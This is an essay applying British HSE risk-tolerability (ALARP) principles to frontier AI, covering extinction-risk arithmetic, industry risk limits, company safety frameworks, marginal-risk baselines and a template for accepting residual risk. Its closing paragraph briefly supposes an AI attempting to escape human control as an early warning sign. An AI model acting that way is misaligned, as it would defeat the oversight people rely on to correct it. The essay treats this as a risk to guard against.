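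In most industries, a company can avoid the calculation by following established good practice. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* notes that a new technology may have none. The company should then follow whatever existing practice applies and adopt every further precaution unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This is a reasonable default for AI, though it still requires some estimate of what each precaution would achieve.

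The possibility of extinction creates a different problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that their systems are safe, notes that if there is even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. No cost could then be grossly disproportionate, so the developer would never be allowed to stop spending.

Giving extinction a finite value hardly helps. At HSE's value for preventing a death, eight billion lives are worth about £10.7 quadrillion. A precaution that cut the risk of extinction by one in a million would be worth £10.7 billion, and with a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to pay up to £107 billion for it. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth more than the world economy produces in a year. A developer therefore can't use ALARP to determine when it has done enough about extinction,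 so the decision depends on the upper limit.

HSE's limits differ greatly when extended to extinction. If everyone dies together, each person's risk equals the risk of extinction, so the individual limit for the public would allow a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The disaster limit is much stricter if the permitted chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths. It would then allow a yearly chance of 1 in 1 million for 10,000 deaths and 1 in 800 billion for eight billion deaths.

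No test or expert could show that an AI system meets a limit of 1 in 800 billion, and HSE warns that its disaster limit may not suit very different hazards. But even the more lenient individual limit would rule out a 1% chance of extinction over a decade, which is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or ten times that limit. Much larger risks can be acceptable in the economists' models because enormous benefits can outweigh them, whereas HSE's upper limit normally applies whatever the benefits.

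ALARP also relies on a political system in which the people at risk have some influence. HSE consults them, Parliament can intervene, and public concern can lead to stricter rules even when the average risk is low. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure activities, although such deaths had been rare. An AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that have no influence over the developer or its regulator. It could also prevent future generations from existing, and HSE acknowledges that there is no agreed way to weigh irreversible effects on future generations.

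### Numerical limits and what the public expects

The table compares limits from older fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* supplies the nuclear figures.

| What the limit covers | Highest risk allowed | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a British worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Death of a member of the British public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
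| Death from a British nuclear plant | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| Accident killing 50 or more at a British industrial site | 1 in 5,000 a year | – |
| Failure of the most critical aircraft systems | 1 in a billion hours | – |
| Cancer from a pesticide residue in American food | 1 in a million over a lifetime | – |

The two limits cover different periods, so they are easier to compare as yearly risks. An aircraft system that just meets its limit has about a 1 in 114,000 chance of failing in a year of continuous flight. The pesticide limit, spread over a 70-year life, is about 1 in 70 million a year.

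AI has no comparable numbers. As *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains, AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. Sixteen developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks that contain such thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticises phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which refers to help with making biological weapons, as too vague to enforce consistently. Capability thresholds also measure only what a system could do. The risk depends as well on who uses the system, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work.

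*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing limits for misuse on expected harm, so that outsiders could compare companies. Risk assessors would choose representative scenarios, such as types of cyberattack, and estimate the harm in each with and without AI. They would then use test scores to estimate how much harm a particular model adds. For biological weapons, one of the dangers that most need a limit, the paper concludes that the evidence is too thin to support a number.

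Some evidence about the risk the public would accept comes from a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). Airline passengers have about a 1 in 30 million chance of dying on each flight, and about 150 die each year. Expert forecasters estimate that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher, and AI experts estimate that it is 30,000 times higher. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares the lower estimate to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

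That estimate amounts to about 600,000 deaths a year, or a risk of 1 in 13,000 per person, which is just within HSE's individual limit for the public. The AI experts' estimate, about 1 in 1,800, is well above the limit. The Australians expected a far lower risk than either estimate. But they could say they expected airline safety without giving anything up, and we can't tell from their answers how many of AI's benefits they would sacrifice to get it.

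### Who judges the remaining risk now

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reduce the risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, but it sets no numerical limit. The Act originally applied this duty to most of these systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

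In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Under the code, each company defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable and leaves a safety margin. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable by those criteria, which regulators can question.

The companies' frameworks also leave the decision inside the company. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, a corporate governance body must approve the safety argument before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level of ability.

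Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, instead of its total risk. For example, Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that companies choose different baselines, which makes their claims hard to compare.

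A baseline that includes other companies' models can hide most of the danger. Suppose two companies sell models that are equally useful to terrorists, and together they create a 10% chance of an attack. If either company withdrew its model, the terrorists would use the other, so each can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. But if both withdrew, the 10% risk would disappear. The baseline can also rise with each release. If each new model is compared with the last and adds one percentage point of risk, ten releases add ten points, though no company reports more than one.

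Marginal risk tells a company whether its own withdrawal would help, but it can't show that the total risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's framework has a weaker version of the same idea. It treats some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do little for society unless all relevant companies adopted them.

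Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It argued that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the world could become less safe. Instead, it promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks. In November 2026, a statement from the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the statement's organisers cited the February decision.

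As in the earlier comparison of a company's options, this reasoning can hold if the first system built determines the outcome, but it fails if every system adds risk. In that case, a promise to stop would have been valuable because it didn't depend on what rivals did. British law would not let a chemical company use this reasoning to remove a safeguard from its own plant, even if a neighbour's unsafe plant doubled the danger to the town.

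The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, leaves the decision with the companies too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee oversees everyone's reports. The auditor can find that every control works as intended without considering whether the remaining risk is too high.

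President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Basu also mentions that laws might follow.

Bills before Congress would give the government more say in whether to accept the remaining risk. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, though it sets no binding federal safety standards. None had become law by early December 2026.

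### What a written acceptance should contain

Whoever accepts a residual risk should write down exactly what they accepted, so that others can challenge it. Suppose a company wants a group of hospitals to use an AI system that sets drug doses. The hospitals treat 200,000 patients and place a million drug orders a year, and a serious error could kill one patient.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Bound | At most one fatal error per million orders, with 95% confidence. This means up to one expected death a year, or a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000 for each patient. |
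| Evidence | Three million test orders without a fatal error. The bound assumes that errors are independent, that real orders resemble the test orders and that the testers would have noticed an error. |
| Who bears the risk | Patients could die. The company and the hospitals could lose money. |
| Who agreed | The medicines regulator and a council of patients, neither of which profits from the system. |
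| What would revoke it | A fatal error, a new version of the model, a new type of drug or patient, or more than a million orders a year. |

A yearly risk of 1 in 200,000 is in HSE's middle region, so the company also has to list the precautions it rejected and explain why. For instance, a pharmacist could check the most dangerous orders, which might halve the risk. At HSE's value for a death, halving the risk would be worth up to about £670,000 a year. The rule of thumb for low risks to the public is that a precaution can be rejected only if it costs more than twice what its benefit is worth, so the company could reject the check only if it cost more than about £1.3 million a year.

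For a superintelligence, the same document would be much harder to complete. The bound would rest on expert judgement instead of trials. Everyone alive would bear the risk, but under the White House accord a committee of the developer's board could agree to it. The conditions for revoking the acceptance would have to be early warnings, such as an attempt to escape human control or a dangerous ability that the developer had not predicted, because nobody could revoke it after a catastrophe.
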